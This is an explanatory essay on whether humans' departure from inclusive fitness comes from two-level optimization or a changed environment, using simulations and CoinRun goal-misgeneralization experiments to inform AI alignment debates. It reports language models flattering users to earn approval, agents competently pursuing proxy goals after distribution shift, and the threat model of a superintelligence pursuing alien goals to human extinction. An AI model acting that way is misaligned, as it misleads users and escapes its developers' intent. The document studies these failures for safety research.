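# Why humans depart from inclusive fitness: a changed environment or two-level optimization?

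## What is the gap between human behaviour and inclusive fitness, and what could explain it?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help their carriers leave descendants become more common over generations. It shaped human appetites, emotions and intelligence, yet people often act in ways that leave them with fewer descendants. They use contraception, eat enough refined sugar to damage their health, and often stop at one or two children when they could raise more. A structural explanation is that selection acts on genes, which build a brain that then learns much of its behaviour for itself, so selection shapes behaviour only indirectly. A competing, historical explanation is that human drives served reproduction well enough in the environment where they evolved, but that environment then changed.

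The choice between these explanations now matters for artificial intelligence as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, use the human case as a warning. AI systems are also produced by optimization, and their developers want them to keep serving their intended purpose.

### Inclusive fitness

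The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in 1964 to explain why animals sometimes help relatives in ways that reduce their own reproduction. An organism's inclusive fitness is its genetic contribution to later generations, through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness (*r*) is 1 between clones, 1/2 between full siblings, 1/4 between half-siblings and 1/8 between cousins.

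Suppose the average woman in a population raises three children and gives her siblings no special help. One woman instead raises two and spends the time she saves in her brother's household, where three more children survive because of her help. Her own two children count in full, and the three extra nieces and nephews count half each because *r* between her and her brother is 1/2. Her total is 2 + (3 × 1/2) = 3.5, against 3 for a woman who never helps, so selection favours helping. If her help had saved only one child, her total would have been 2.5, and selection would have worked against helping.

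Hamilton's rule gives the general form. Selection favours a helpful trait when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. In the example, *rb* is 1.5 and *c* is 1. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) writes the same calculation as an equation, *W* = *w̄* + (*β*₀ + *β*₁*r*)Δ*z*. Here *w̄* is the population's average reproductive success (3 in the example) and Δ*z* is how far the individual's behaviour departs from the average. The effect of that departure is *β*₀ on her own reproduction (−1) and *β*₁ on her relative's (+3). If a full switch to helping counts as Δ*z* = 1, *W* is again 3.5.

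The rules on what to leave out matter as much. Children her brother would have had without her help don't count toward her inclusive fitness. If the nieces she helped later help her rear a late third child, that child counts toward their inclusive fitness, not hers. Wild and West explain that each offspring should count only once, and that counting both the help a helper gave and the help she later receives makes helping look more beneficial than it is.

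Biologists do not take any of this as a description of what organisms want. Wild and West call it an extremely useful approximation that selection makes organisms look *as if* they were designed to maximize their fitness. Even this has conditions, as Birch (2017) points out in *The inclusive fitness controversy*. Hamilton's quantity makes sense for an individual only if the effects of different actors on reproduction add up, and if each effect depends on the actor's genes alone. Birch thinks real populations are unlikely to meet those assumptions exactly, though they come close when selection is weak in a particular way. The common remark that evolution "optimized humans for inclusive fitness" is therefore useful shorthand, as long as nobody reads a human motive into it.

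### Two gaps

The *motive gap*, which is wide in humans, is the difference between what an agent wants and the criterion on which selection or training worked. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky observes that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, so no ancestor can have been aiming at it as such. A creature that did aim at it would have no interest in sex with contraception and would give up sweets on learning that they now reduced its fitness. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net burden on the family, and then end her own life.

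Ignorance cannot fully explain the gap, because people now understand fitness and still do not adopt it as a goal. Soares notes in *A central AI alignment problem* that humans would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and told them to calculate the fitness value of each meal. Love of children comes close to a concern for fitness, since most people want children and parents care about them fiercely, but parents care about the child rather than genetic fitness. Adoptive parents love children who carry none of their family's genes, and few parents rank their offspring by expected grandchildren.

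The *outcome gap* is how far an agent's result on the criterion falls short of what it could achieve. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares illustrates this by saying that if people cared about reproduction above all, they would compete for places in sperm and egg banks as hard as they now compete for higher education. Hardly anyone does, and birth rates in rich countries have fallen.

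The outcome gap is measured against what people could achieve, so the size of the human population doesn't settle whether there is one, even though humans vastly outnumber every other ape. A couple with one child and the means to raise four may still fall short. This is uncertain because parents who stop at two can invest more in each child, and the number of children in one generation only roughly indicates the number of descendants several generations later. The outcome gap is real in the sperm-bank case but harder to measure in ordinary families.

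Either gap can exist without the other. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a squirrel that hides nuts because it wants to hide nuts. It plausibly has no idea that this will provide food in winter, let alone offspring in spring. Its motives have nothing to do with fitness, yet in an ordinary forest its habits serve fitness tolerably. The supplement also mentions a handful of studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70 percent of their nuts. Whether that is an outcome gap depends on what was "open to" the squirrel, which has to mean open to an animal with the brain it has. Otherwise, every creature would fall short of some better one that somebody could imagine. Conversely, an agent could want nothing except fitness and be bad at getting it. Yudkowsky thinks an early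 human with that single goal would have failed badly, because biologists worked out the causes of reproductive success, such as reciprocal altruism and costly signalling, only in the last century or so.

A motive gap can exist for a very long time before it produces an outcome gap. Soares asks the Clearer Thinking audience to imagine two groups observing ancient humans. One group thinks humans care about reproduction itself. The other thinks humans care about various things that happen to lead to reproduction, and will invent birth control once they have the technology. Both groups expect cleverer humans to leave more descendants in the ancestral environment, so they can't tell from the ancestors' success which theory is right. They would have to wait for circumstances in which caring about sex and caring about offspring lead to different actions.

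### Optimization, in one level and in two

Optimization is a search for something that scores well on a criterion. In machine learning the criterion is usually a *loss function*, a formula that turns a system's errors into a single number, with lower numbers better. The standard search method is *gradient descent*. Suppose a program multiplies its input by one adjustable number, *w*. In the training example, the input is 2 and the correct answer is 6, and the loss is the squared error. With *w* at 1, the program outputs 2 and the loss is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss at that point as −16, so raising *w* will lower the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small step size and subtracts the result from *w*. With a step size of 0.05, *w* moves from 1 to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. After enough repetitions, *w* settles at 3.

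A large language model has billions of these adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or weights, and gradient descent nudges them in the same way at every step. This is *direct training*, in which feedback on behaviour changes the parameters that produce that behaviour.

Soares also describes natural selection as a hill-climbing process, one that keeps small variations that do better. But in an animal that learns, the process has two levels, an arrangement called *two-level* or *bi-level optimization*. At the outer level, selection changes the frequency of genes, some of which build the *reward circuitry*, the inherited brain systems that decide which experiences reinforce behaviour. At the inner level, the brain learns from those rewards over a lifetime. Selection adjusts the circuitry between generations, according to who left descendants, but does not adjust what a particular person learned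 during their life.

Yudkowsky's Read the Sequences essay explains why brains evolved to pursue rewards rather than fitness itself. The chain from eating sugary food in autumn to having offspring the next summer runs through digestion, stored fat, winter survival and spring mating, and no early animal could have reasoned through it. An animal whose brain rewards sweetness only has to work out how to get more apples. Sweetness is a *proxy*, a cue that goes with fitness in some environments but isn't the same thing. When brains capable of long-range planning appeared, they planned how to get the rewards that already existed, because rebuilding the motivational system around fitness would have been a far larger change than adding planning to the old one.

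The remaining term, *distribution shift*, means a difference between the situations in which a system was selected or trained and those in which it then acts. In the toy program, "multiply by three" and "add four" both give 6 on the single training example, so a learner flexible enough to adopt either rule would get a perfect score with either. On the input 10, the first rule gives 30 and the second gives 14. The feedback in training was accurate, but the training set contained no case in which the two rules gave different outputs.

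### The warning about AI

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the claim that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Gradient descent strengthens whatever internal mechanism most easily improves the score, and the easiest mechanism may well be a proxy. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives flattery as a current example. Training often rewarded language models for pleasing users, and the data did not distinguish "do what helps the person" from "do what makes the person press thumbs-up". The difference is small for most users but can be disastrous for a user on the edge of psychosis.

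They then argue that such differences grow with ability. A more capable system has more options, including some it never had in training, and some of these satisfy the proxy far better than the intended goal does. Humans, for example, made sweets once they could make their own food. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his fullest statement of the case, Yudkowsky adds a reason why ability should outpace good aims. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and these errors push it towards a true one. But a system whose goal matches the intended one on every training case and differs only elsewhere makes no errors in training that would correct the goal. Soares likewise argues that many different kinds of training pull a system towards general competence, while no comparable pull acts on what the system uses that competence for. The argument ends with a superintelligent AI that uses the world's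 resources for purposes alien to its makers, causing human extinction as a side effect.

It is hard to dispute that people are not fitness maximizers, but it is a separate claim that an AI which related to human welfare as people relate to fitness would bring catastrophe. That claim needs premises about how far the AI's aims would drift, how much power it would have, and whether anyone could notice and correct the drift in time. Summaries of the book tend to make more modest claims. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* presents evolution as a cautionary tale for people who expect that selecting for friendly responses will yield a friendly AI. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the core claim as the idea that knowing what process formed a mind helps little in predicting what that mind will want *outside* the context of its selection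 or training.

The word "outside" matters in that paraphrase, and Yudkowsky's own wording also refers to a changed environment. In item 16 of the MIRI essay, which addresses this exact subject, he denies that hard training on a precise loss function creates an AI that "continues to pursue that exact loss function in distribution-shifted environments". His next sentence, that humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness, is about motives and would have been as true on the savannah. The passage is therefore more mixed than the purely structural argument critics often take him to be making, in which an outer process builds an inner mind that then pursues its own goals.

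Item 15 puts more weight on history. Yudkowsky writes that the link between human behaviour and fitness survived farming and broke only later, when a burst of new technology, including contraception, arrived much faster than selection could respond. But humans made that technology themselves. Item 12 generalizes this point by treating a rise in intelligence as itself a drastic shift in distribution, because it opens up new options. For Yudkowsky, then, a capable enough mind brings about a changed environment itself.

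### Two counterfactuals

Modern humans are the product of two levels of optimization, and they live in an environment unlike the one in which their reward circuitry evolved. Because both proposed causes are present, we can't tell from the human case alone which one produced the gap between human behaviour and inclusive fitness. To separate them, we need to ask whether the gap would appear with two levels of optimization in an unchanged environment, and whether it would appear with only one level in a changed environment.

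| | Same environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct optimization (one level)** | Open: does a gap appear with neither cause present? | Open: is a changed environment enough? |
| **Indirect optimization (two levels)** | Open: are two levels enough? | Modern humans: a motive gap and an outcome gap |

If two-level optimization is the cause, a gap should appear even when the environment stays the same, and direct optimization should prevent one even when the environment changes. That would be good news for AI developers, whose methods are much more direct than evolution's. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope takes a related view and attributes the sudden leap in human capabilities to reasons specific to evolution. If the changed environment is the cause, a gap should appear under both kinds of optimization, and gradient descent's directness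 would not prevent it on its own. It might also take both causes together to produce a gap, as they would have in modern humans.

Gradient descent is in the table's top row, but Yudkowsky classes it with natural selection as an *outer* process, arguing that a large enough network may come to contain a planner with goals of its own. On that view, a trained AI also has two levels. Still, gradient descent keeps adjusting the planner's own parameters throughout training, whereas selection never edits a brain's learned habits. In the table, "direct" means that feedback keeps adjusting what produces the behaviour, whether or not the network contains a planner.

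The top-left cell may have little or no gap in outcomes, since a system trained directly on a criterion and used where it was trained should do reasonably well by that criterion. Its motives are less certain. In item 16, Yudkowsky also claims that the first solutions a limited search finds will satisfy the outer criterion without containing it as a goal. He presents this as a general fact about such searches, without mentioning genes or a second level. If it is true, all four cells contain a motive gap, and the changed environment explains only why that gap starts to affect outcomes. Similarly, the toy program has already learned either to triple or to add four while every input is 2, but no test with that input can show which.

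## Could two-level optimization produce the gap in an unchanged environment?

Nobody can observe a world in which the ancestral environment never changed and people never farmed, refined sugar or made contraceptives. A worked example and several computer simulations approximate such a world.

### From gene to habit

Suppose a gene variant makes sweet tastes slightly more rewarding. An animal that carries it is born knowing nothing about the local trees, but it is a little more likely than its neighbours to repeat whatever led to something sweet. Over the years it learns which trees bear fruit, when, and how to reach them. If the extra fruit leaves it better fed, it will on average raise slightly more offspring, and the variant will become slightly more common. The animal's offspring inherit the taste but have to learn about the trees for themselves.

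Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives rough numbers for this cycle. If a brain makes two learning updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each adjustment of the species' genes. Two updates a second is a deliberately low guess, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the ratio would still be more than a million to one. Humans lose less at death than other animals do, because they pass on part of what they learned through culture. But cultural learning still happens at the inner level, since a child whose grandmother teaches her which berries are safe learns with the reward circuitry that her genes built.

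### What selection cannot reach

Critics of the evolution analogy give several reasons why selection controls behaviour only loosely. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, give one in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that a genome holds very little information compared with a brain, and none of what the animal learns during its life.

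They give no figures, but textbook figures support their claim. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most two bits, or about 750 megabytes in total. Estimates of the number of connections in a human brain are often around 100 trillion. Even if the whole genome specified connections, it would have only about one bit for every 17,000 of them. Most of the detail must come from elsewhere, and learning supplies much of it.

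Selection may still have had room for one short goal, such as "leave descendants". Spiders build webs without lessons, so a genome can specify quite elaborate behaviour when the same behaviour works generation after generation, and this goal looks much simpler than a web. But a reward circuit needs something to respond to. Receptors on the tongue detect sweetness and receptors in the skin detect touch, but no receptor detects inclusive fitness. A brain may in time form an idea of its own genetic contribution, as biologists' brains now do. Genes could attach a reward to that idea only if it appeared in a recognizable form in brain after brain for many generations, and it never appeared in ancestral humans.

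In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues quote a similar argument from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would do best by wanting as many descendants as possible. Without that understanding, it does better if it also values intermediate things such as food and sex.

Pope adds that evolution does not intervene when an animal is failing to learn what would help its fitness. If a young woman picks up a habit that will leave her childless, the only evolutionary effect is that the next generation carries fewer copies of her genes. By contrast, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that lets engineers adjust an artificial agent's rewards during its lifetime, based on its experience so far. Genes can do a little of this,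 since hunger makes food more rewarding. But those adjustments are inherited, and selection could shape them only for situations that recurred often enough.

### Training the trainer

Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to training a "meta-algorithm", a program that trains a neural network. Someone who can adjust only that program will find it hard to predict the quirks of the resulting network. They think gradient descent resembles the learning inside a human brain more than it resembles evolution, because gradient descent and the brain's learning both directly change the connections that determine behaviour. As an example, they say a child who grows up where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will very probably come to agree. They conclude, "You do get what you train for". They give no data for the example, and many adults abandon beliefs that everyone around them held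 when they were children.

Pope reaches a similar conclusion by asking what an AI developer would have to do to repeat evolution's result. The developer would have to build an inner learner whose training objective leaves out the developer's aims, give it roughly a billion times more optimization than the outer process gets, and let it run without supervision. Pope thinks no sane developer would do this, and compares evolution to a car maker that fits landmines as hubcaps, whose explosions hold no lessons for other car makers.

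Some evidence from engineering practice supports the point behind the joke. Model-agnostic meta-learning, a well-known two-level method, used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance. A ratio of 40 is therefore already wasteful, and a ratio of a billion is far beyond anything developers have reason to try.

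Pope calls the near-total mismatch between human values and inclusive fitness "an easily predicted consequence" of two-level optimization. That may well be right about motives, but neither essay separates what people want from how well they do by the standard of fitness. In an unchanged environment, people could care nothing about fitness and still do well by that standard. A developer who trains a network directly could also still produce a mismatch, because a mismatch can have more than one cause. Pope also denies that modern humans count as the system that evolution trained, which is a separate dispute.

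### An animal that lives 100 days

*Learning and evolution* contrasts the feedback available at the two levels. For natural selection, the feedback is one number per individual, its count of offspring. The individual itself receives a constant stream of sensations, which are only very indirect evidence of how well it is doing. Evolution may be able to turn some of those sensations into reinforcement signals.

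Suppose an animal lives for exactly 100 days and eats three times a day. Five kinds of plant grow in its valley. One is nourishing and tastes sweet, while the other four only fill the stomach. The sweet plant differs from valley to valley, and the young scatter widely, so a gene for eating red leaves would help in some valleys and be useless in the rest. On its last day the animal turns its stored food into eggs, about one for every 60 nourishing meals, and dies. The mix of valleys stays the same in every generation.

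One genome might build a brain that rewards only offspring, and another a brain that rewards sweetness. The first animal gets its only reward on day 100, after choosing 300 meals blindly. By chance, a fifth of them are nourishing, so it gets 60 good meals, enough for one egg. The second animal gets a signal from every meal. It tries each plant once, finds the sweet one and eats only that for the remaining 295 meals. It ends with 296 good meals, enough for almost five eggs. If offspring copy their parent's genome exactly and one animal in a hundred starts with the sweetness genome, about 97 in a hundred will have it after five generations.

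These animals want sweetness and have no interest in eggs, so their motive gap is as wide as it could be. But their outcome gap is very small. They get 296 good meals, and an animal born knowing which plant to eat would get 300. They lose the other four because they have to learn which plant to eat.

A genome that rewarded both sweetness and offspring would do no better. The reward for eggs would come when the animal had no meals left to choose, so selection could not favour it over sweetness alone. If the animal instead laid eggs every ten days, a reward for eggs would carry some information, provided the brain could work out which meals had produced them. The animal would still learn the same thing from sweetness within two days.

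### Simulated rewards

I chose these numbers to make the point, so the example shows only that the mechanism is coherent.

 Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put the same idea to a test by searching thousands of possible reward functions for the one that gave a learning agent the highest fitness. In symbols, they looked for

*r*\* = arg maxᵣ E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *r* is a candidate reward function, and *h* is the history of one life, in which an agent learns from *r* in a randomly chosen environment. *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over many lives. The candidates include a *fitness-based* reward, which is given exactly when fitness rises. The winner is the candidate with the highest average fitness, so it can't do worse than the fitness-based reward, and the experiments test whether it does better. The winner is chosen and scored in the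 same kind of environment, so there is no distribution shift.

In the Hungry-Thirsty world, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary from life to life. Eating ends hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

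The best of 3,240 reward functions gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent with these rewards gets a higher reward by drinking, even when it has eaten nothing. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst in this way, and the ideal penalty was in a narrow range around 0.04. When the reward for quenching thirst was too large, agents drank so much that they ate too little.

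In the Boxes world, a more striking case, two boxes hold food that escapes one step after the agent opens them, so the agent has to eat immediately. In one condition, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life and hold food from then on. Every life follows this pattern, like a childhood followed by adulthood. The best of some 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box less unpleasant to a hungry agent (−0.01) than its usual state (−0.05).

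Agents with that reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which did nothing for their fitness at the time and would have seemed a waste of time to anyone who watched only that half. When food appeared, they immediately collected it at nearly full speed, while agents with the fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes was useful.

An exhaustive search identifies the reward that selection would favour, but it doesn't show that selection would find it. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* partly addresses this by using a search that breeds and mutates candidate reward functions. This search also found rewards that outperformed the one taken directly from the task. The paper suggests that such a search may be most useful when environments are varied, when they change over time, or when lifetimes are short. Early humans faced varied environments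 and had short lifetimes.

The motive gap in these simulated worlds was also only partial. "Fitness" meant eating, which the agent could sense, and the winning reward functions still rewarded eating. A real animal cannot sense its genetic contribution, so its rewards should depart further from fitness than the simulated ones did.

### Why the learner's limits matter

An agent can do much better with a proxy reward than with a reward for the goal alone. In their 2010 article, Singh and colleagues placed an agent on a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the agent can't see it until it gets there. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating ate an average of 1.1 worms, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward function, an agent ate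 408.7. That function put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the agent had not done recently.

The agent with the fitness-based reward failed because its model of the world was too simple. The model predicted food where the agent had found it before, but the next worm was always somewhere else. The other agent's taste for novelty kept it moving from corridor to corridor. Although its motives were further from the criterion than those of the agent that cared only about eating, it did hundreds of times better on that criterion.

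Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked when this advantage disappears. They let the agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The longest route to a worm needed eight steps of planning. An agent that could plan at least that far did as well as possible with worms as its only reward. Agents with shorter foresight did better when they were also rewarded for novelty, and at some planning depths this helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

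Their other experiments handicapped the agent in different ways. In one, the worm was hidden again. In another, the agent could not distinguish between two locations inside a dark room, and in a third it did not account for a fan blowing it away from the worm. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

| Agent | Hidden worm | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
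| Reward for eating only | 0.009 | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 | 89.5 | 80.6 |
| Agent without the handicap, or close to the optimum | 115.3 | 90.3 | 82.6 |

In the dark room, an agent rewarded only for eating kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalized being in places the agent predicted badly, so the agent took the long way round and performed almost optimally. With the hidden worm, even the best reward left the agent 35 percent short of one that could remember where it had already looked.

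So two-level optimization produces a motive gap in some cases but not all. It does so when the learner is too short-lived, short-sighted or ill-informed to learn fitness-maximizing behaviour from a reward for fitness. Singh and colleagues make this point about the Boxes world, where a simple fitness-based reward would suffice if agents lived long enough to learn the best behaviour in a stable environment. Humans are far from meeting that condition. Even for an ideal learner, selection would not favour fitness as the goal over another reward that led to the same behaviour.

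### Learners that evolve

In these experiments an outside program measured fitness and picked the best reward. David Ackley and Michael Littman had built a simulation without such a program in 1991. Their simulated agents lived among plants, trees and carnivores, and reproduced if they ate enough and survived. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. An *action network* turned what the agent sensed into movement and could change through learning. An *evaluation network*, a miniature version of reward circuitry, rated how good the agent's situation was and stayed fixed for life. If the rating rose from one step to the next, the agent became more likely to repeat what it had just done, and if the rating fell, it became less likely to.

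Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, but they published no statistical tests and few of their settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone and 837 for evolution alone. Agents with fixed random networks lasted 905 steps, and agents that moved at random lasted 864.

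Evolution alone did worse than wandering at random, probably because selection had very little time to work in 2,000 steps. For the same reason, the 6 percent advantage of learning with evolution over learning alone is weak evidence of how good inherited goals eventually become. Changing the form of the agent's decision rules had a larger effect. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, populations with learning and evolution lasted 1,277 steps.

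Ackley and Littman's much longer runs, of more than three million steps, showed an effect called *shielding*, in which good inherited reflexes can protect a bad evaluation network from selection. Suppose an agent's reflexes already carry it away from carnivores. Its evaluation network could then rate being near carnivores as good without reducing the agent's fitness, as long as the reflexes held. Inherited goals can therefore drift away from fitness when the agent's survival and reproduction don't depend on them. In the grid worlds, by contrast, the motive gap came from proxies that were useful.

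### When outcomes suffer as well

Shielding can eventually harm agents even if the environment doesn't change. If an agent lives long enough for learning to weaken its reflexes, it will start to approach carnivores. Selection then acts against the faulty evaluation network, but only after some agents have died.

A proxy can also be unreliable from the start. Suppose that in one valley in ten, the 100-day animal's sweet plant contains no nourishment and a bland one does. An animal there gets a single good meal while sampling and lays no eggs. Across all ten valleys, animals with the sweetness genome now average 266.5 good meals, about 10 percent fewer than before. Animals with the genome that rewards only offspring average 60, so selection still keeps the sweetness genome. The outcome gap in the tenth valley would last until a mutation produced a better reward, such as one for feeling well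 fed some hours after a meal.

The 35 percent shortfall with the hidden worm is a large outcome gap if the comparison is with an agent that has a better memory. But there is little or no gap relative to the best an agent with the same brain could do, because the search was already for the reward that served such an agent best.

In a stable environment, selection works against any shortfall that a heritable change could reduce, so a large and easily avoidable outcome gap is hard to explain by two-level optimization alone. Soares gives the example of the sperm bank, which hardly anyone competes to use. If sperm banks had existed for the last hundred thousand years, men with even a slight inherited liking for them would have left far more descendants than other men. Their descendants today would probably find donating as attractive as food or sex, and many would try to donate, though they would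 still not want inclusive fitness itself.

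## Could a changed environment produce the gap with only one level of optimization?

Gradient descent has more control over behaviour than natural selection does, because it directly adjusts the parameters that produce an action and can do so many thousands of times in one training run. If a second level of optimization fully explained the gap, a system trained this way should keep pursuing its intended goal when its environment changes. Several groups have tested this with small game-playing agents, and the agents often pursued something else.

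### Two goals, one set of rewards

Call the set of situations in training *D*. Let *f*(*x*) be the reward that the intended goal gives in situation *x*, counting what the agent does as part of the situation. Let *g*(*x*) be the reward that some other goal would give. Suppose that

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*, but *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for some *x* outside *D*.

Gradient descent updates parameters using the slope of the loss, which depends only on rewards in *D*. Those rewards are the same under *f* and *g*, so every update is the same too. Training runs for *f* and *g* with the same starting parameters and random choices would therefore produce identical systems. Where *f* and *g* require different actions, that system must fail at least one of them.

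Feedback cannot distinguish between the two goals, just as an input of 2 cannot show whether the toy program learned to triple or to add four. Giving the same rewards twice as often would not help.

Something other than feedback then determines which goal the system learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point to chance, such as the random starting parameters, and *inductive bias*, a learning system's tendency to arrive at some solutions sooner than others. In one of their examples, an assistant learns Alice's taste in flights from two of her past choices. It scores each flight by multiplying the cost, the number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 or 0) by three weights, then adding the results. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, because she dislikes all three and stops most of all. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, so it wrongly favors flights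 that are more expensive or fly at night.

| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: cost 7, non-stop, night (Alice's pick) | −10 | 9 |
| Choice 1: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Choice 1: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Choice 2: cost 8, non-stop, night (Alice's pick) | −11 | 10 |
| Choice 2: cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Choice 2: cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
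| New choice: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New choice: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

The assistant's weights select the right flight both times because each choice included only one non-stop flight, and the number of stops was enough to decide it. When two flights are both non-stop, the weights select the one Alice would hate. This assistant is only a search over three numbers and contains nothing like a brain built by genes.

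### A definition that allows for rare exceptions

Training sets are seldom completely ambiguous between the two goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define a kind of distribution shift that allows for a few training cases in which the two goals require different behavior. They call each situation a *level*, as in a video game. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and its *return* is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less.

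A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best possible return on the true goal. A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* consists of five things,

⟨*α*, *β*, *C*, Λ_train, Λ_deploy⟩, with 0 ≤ *α* < *β* ≤ 1 and *C* ≥ 0.

The two Λs are the mixes of levels in training and in later use. *C*-distinguishing levels make up a share *α* of the training mix and a share *β* of the later one, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when *α* is near zero and *β* is near one.

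For example, a mouse in a maze might be rewarded for reaching cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 99 of every 100 training mazes, so *α* is 0.01. Later the cheese is elsewhere in 95 of every 100 mazes, so *β* is 0.95. A mouse that runs to the corner and stays there misses the cheese in those mazes. If missing it always lowers the mouse's return by more than 0.8, on a scale where the highest return is 1, *C* can be 0.8.

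Abdel Sadek's team then prove that such a mouse can get through training. Suppose training stops once a policy is within *ε* of the best possible average return. If *α* ≤ *ε*, some policy passes that test, pursues the proxy perfectly in later use, and falls more than *βC* short of the best return there. It passes because a policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the rest, so its average loss in training is at most *α*. With *ε* at 0.02, the corner-seeking mouse easily passes, and afterwards it loses more than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 per maze. The theorem shows only that such a policy is among the acceptable ones, and experiments are needed to tell whether training finds it.

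### The coin at the end of the level

This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. It occurs when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though its training feedback was correct. In *goal misspecification*, by contrast, the designers reward the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the game CoinRun to illustrate the difference, because the agent in CoinRun is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin.

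*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how trained agents perform on unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle ends the level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the main one, they trained an agent on the game CoinRun for 200 million steps, using 100,000 computer-generated levels that all had the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. Then they put the agent in levels with the coin at a random place it could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

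The failure rate is hard to measure because an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the resulting agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

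Shah and colleagues also ran the experiment, and their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. So the coin may have influenced their agent's behavior, but only slightly.

The most informative result came from changing the training levels slightly. When the coin was at a random place in just 2 percent of them, the agent failed far less often in the test, and more random placement helped further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere. The reward rule and the learning method stayed the same throughout, but the training levels now included some where running right was not enough to get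 the coin.

A maze experiment by Langosco's team gives a reason not to treat 2 percent as a general threshold. They trained agents to find cheese in the top-right corner, then widened the area in which the cheese could appear. The agents kept relying on location until that area was quite large, even though location had already become unreliable.

### Keys that open nothing

In CoinRun the proxy matched the intended goal perfectly during training. The match is looser in Keys and Chests, another environment Langosco and colleagues built. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. That ratio was reversed in the test mazes.

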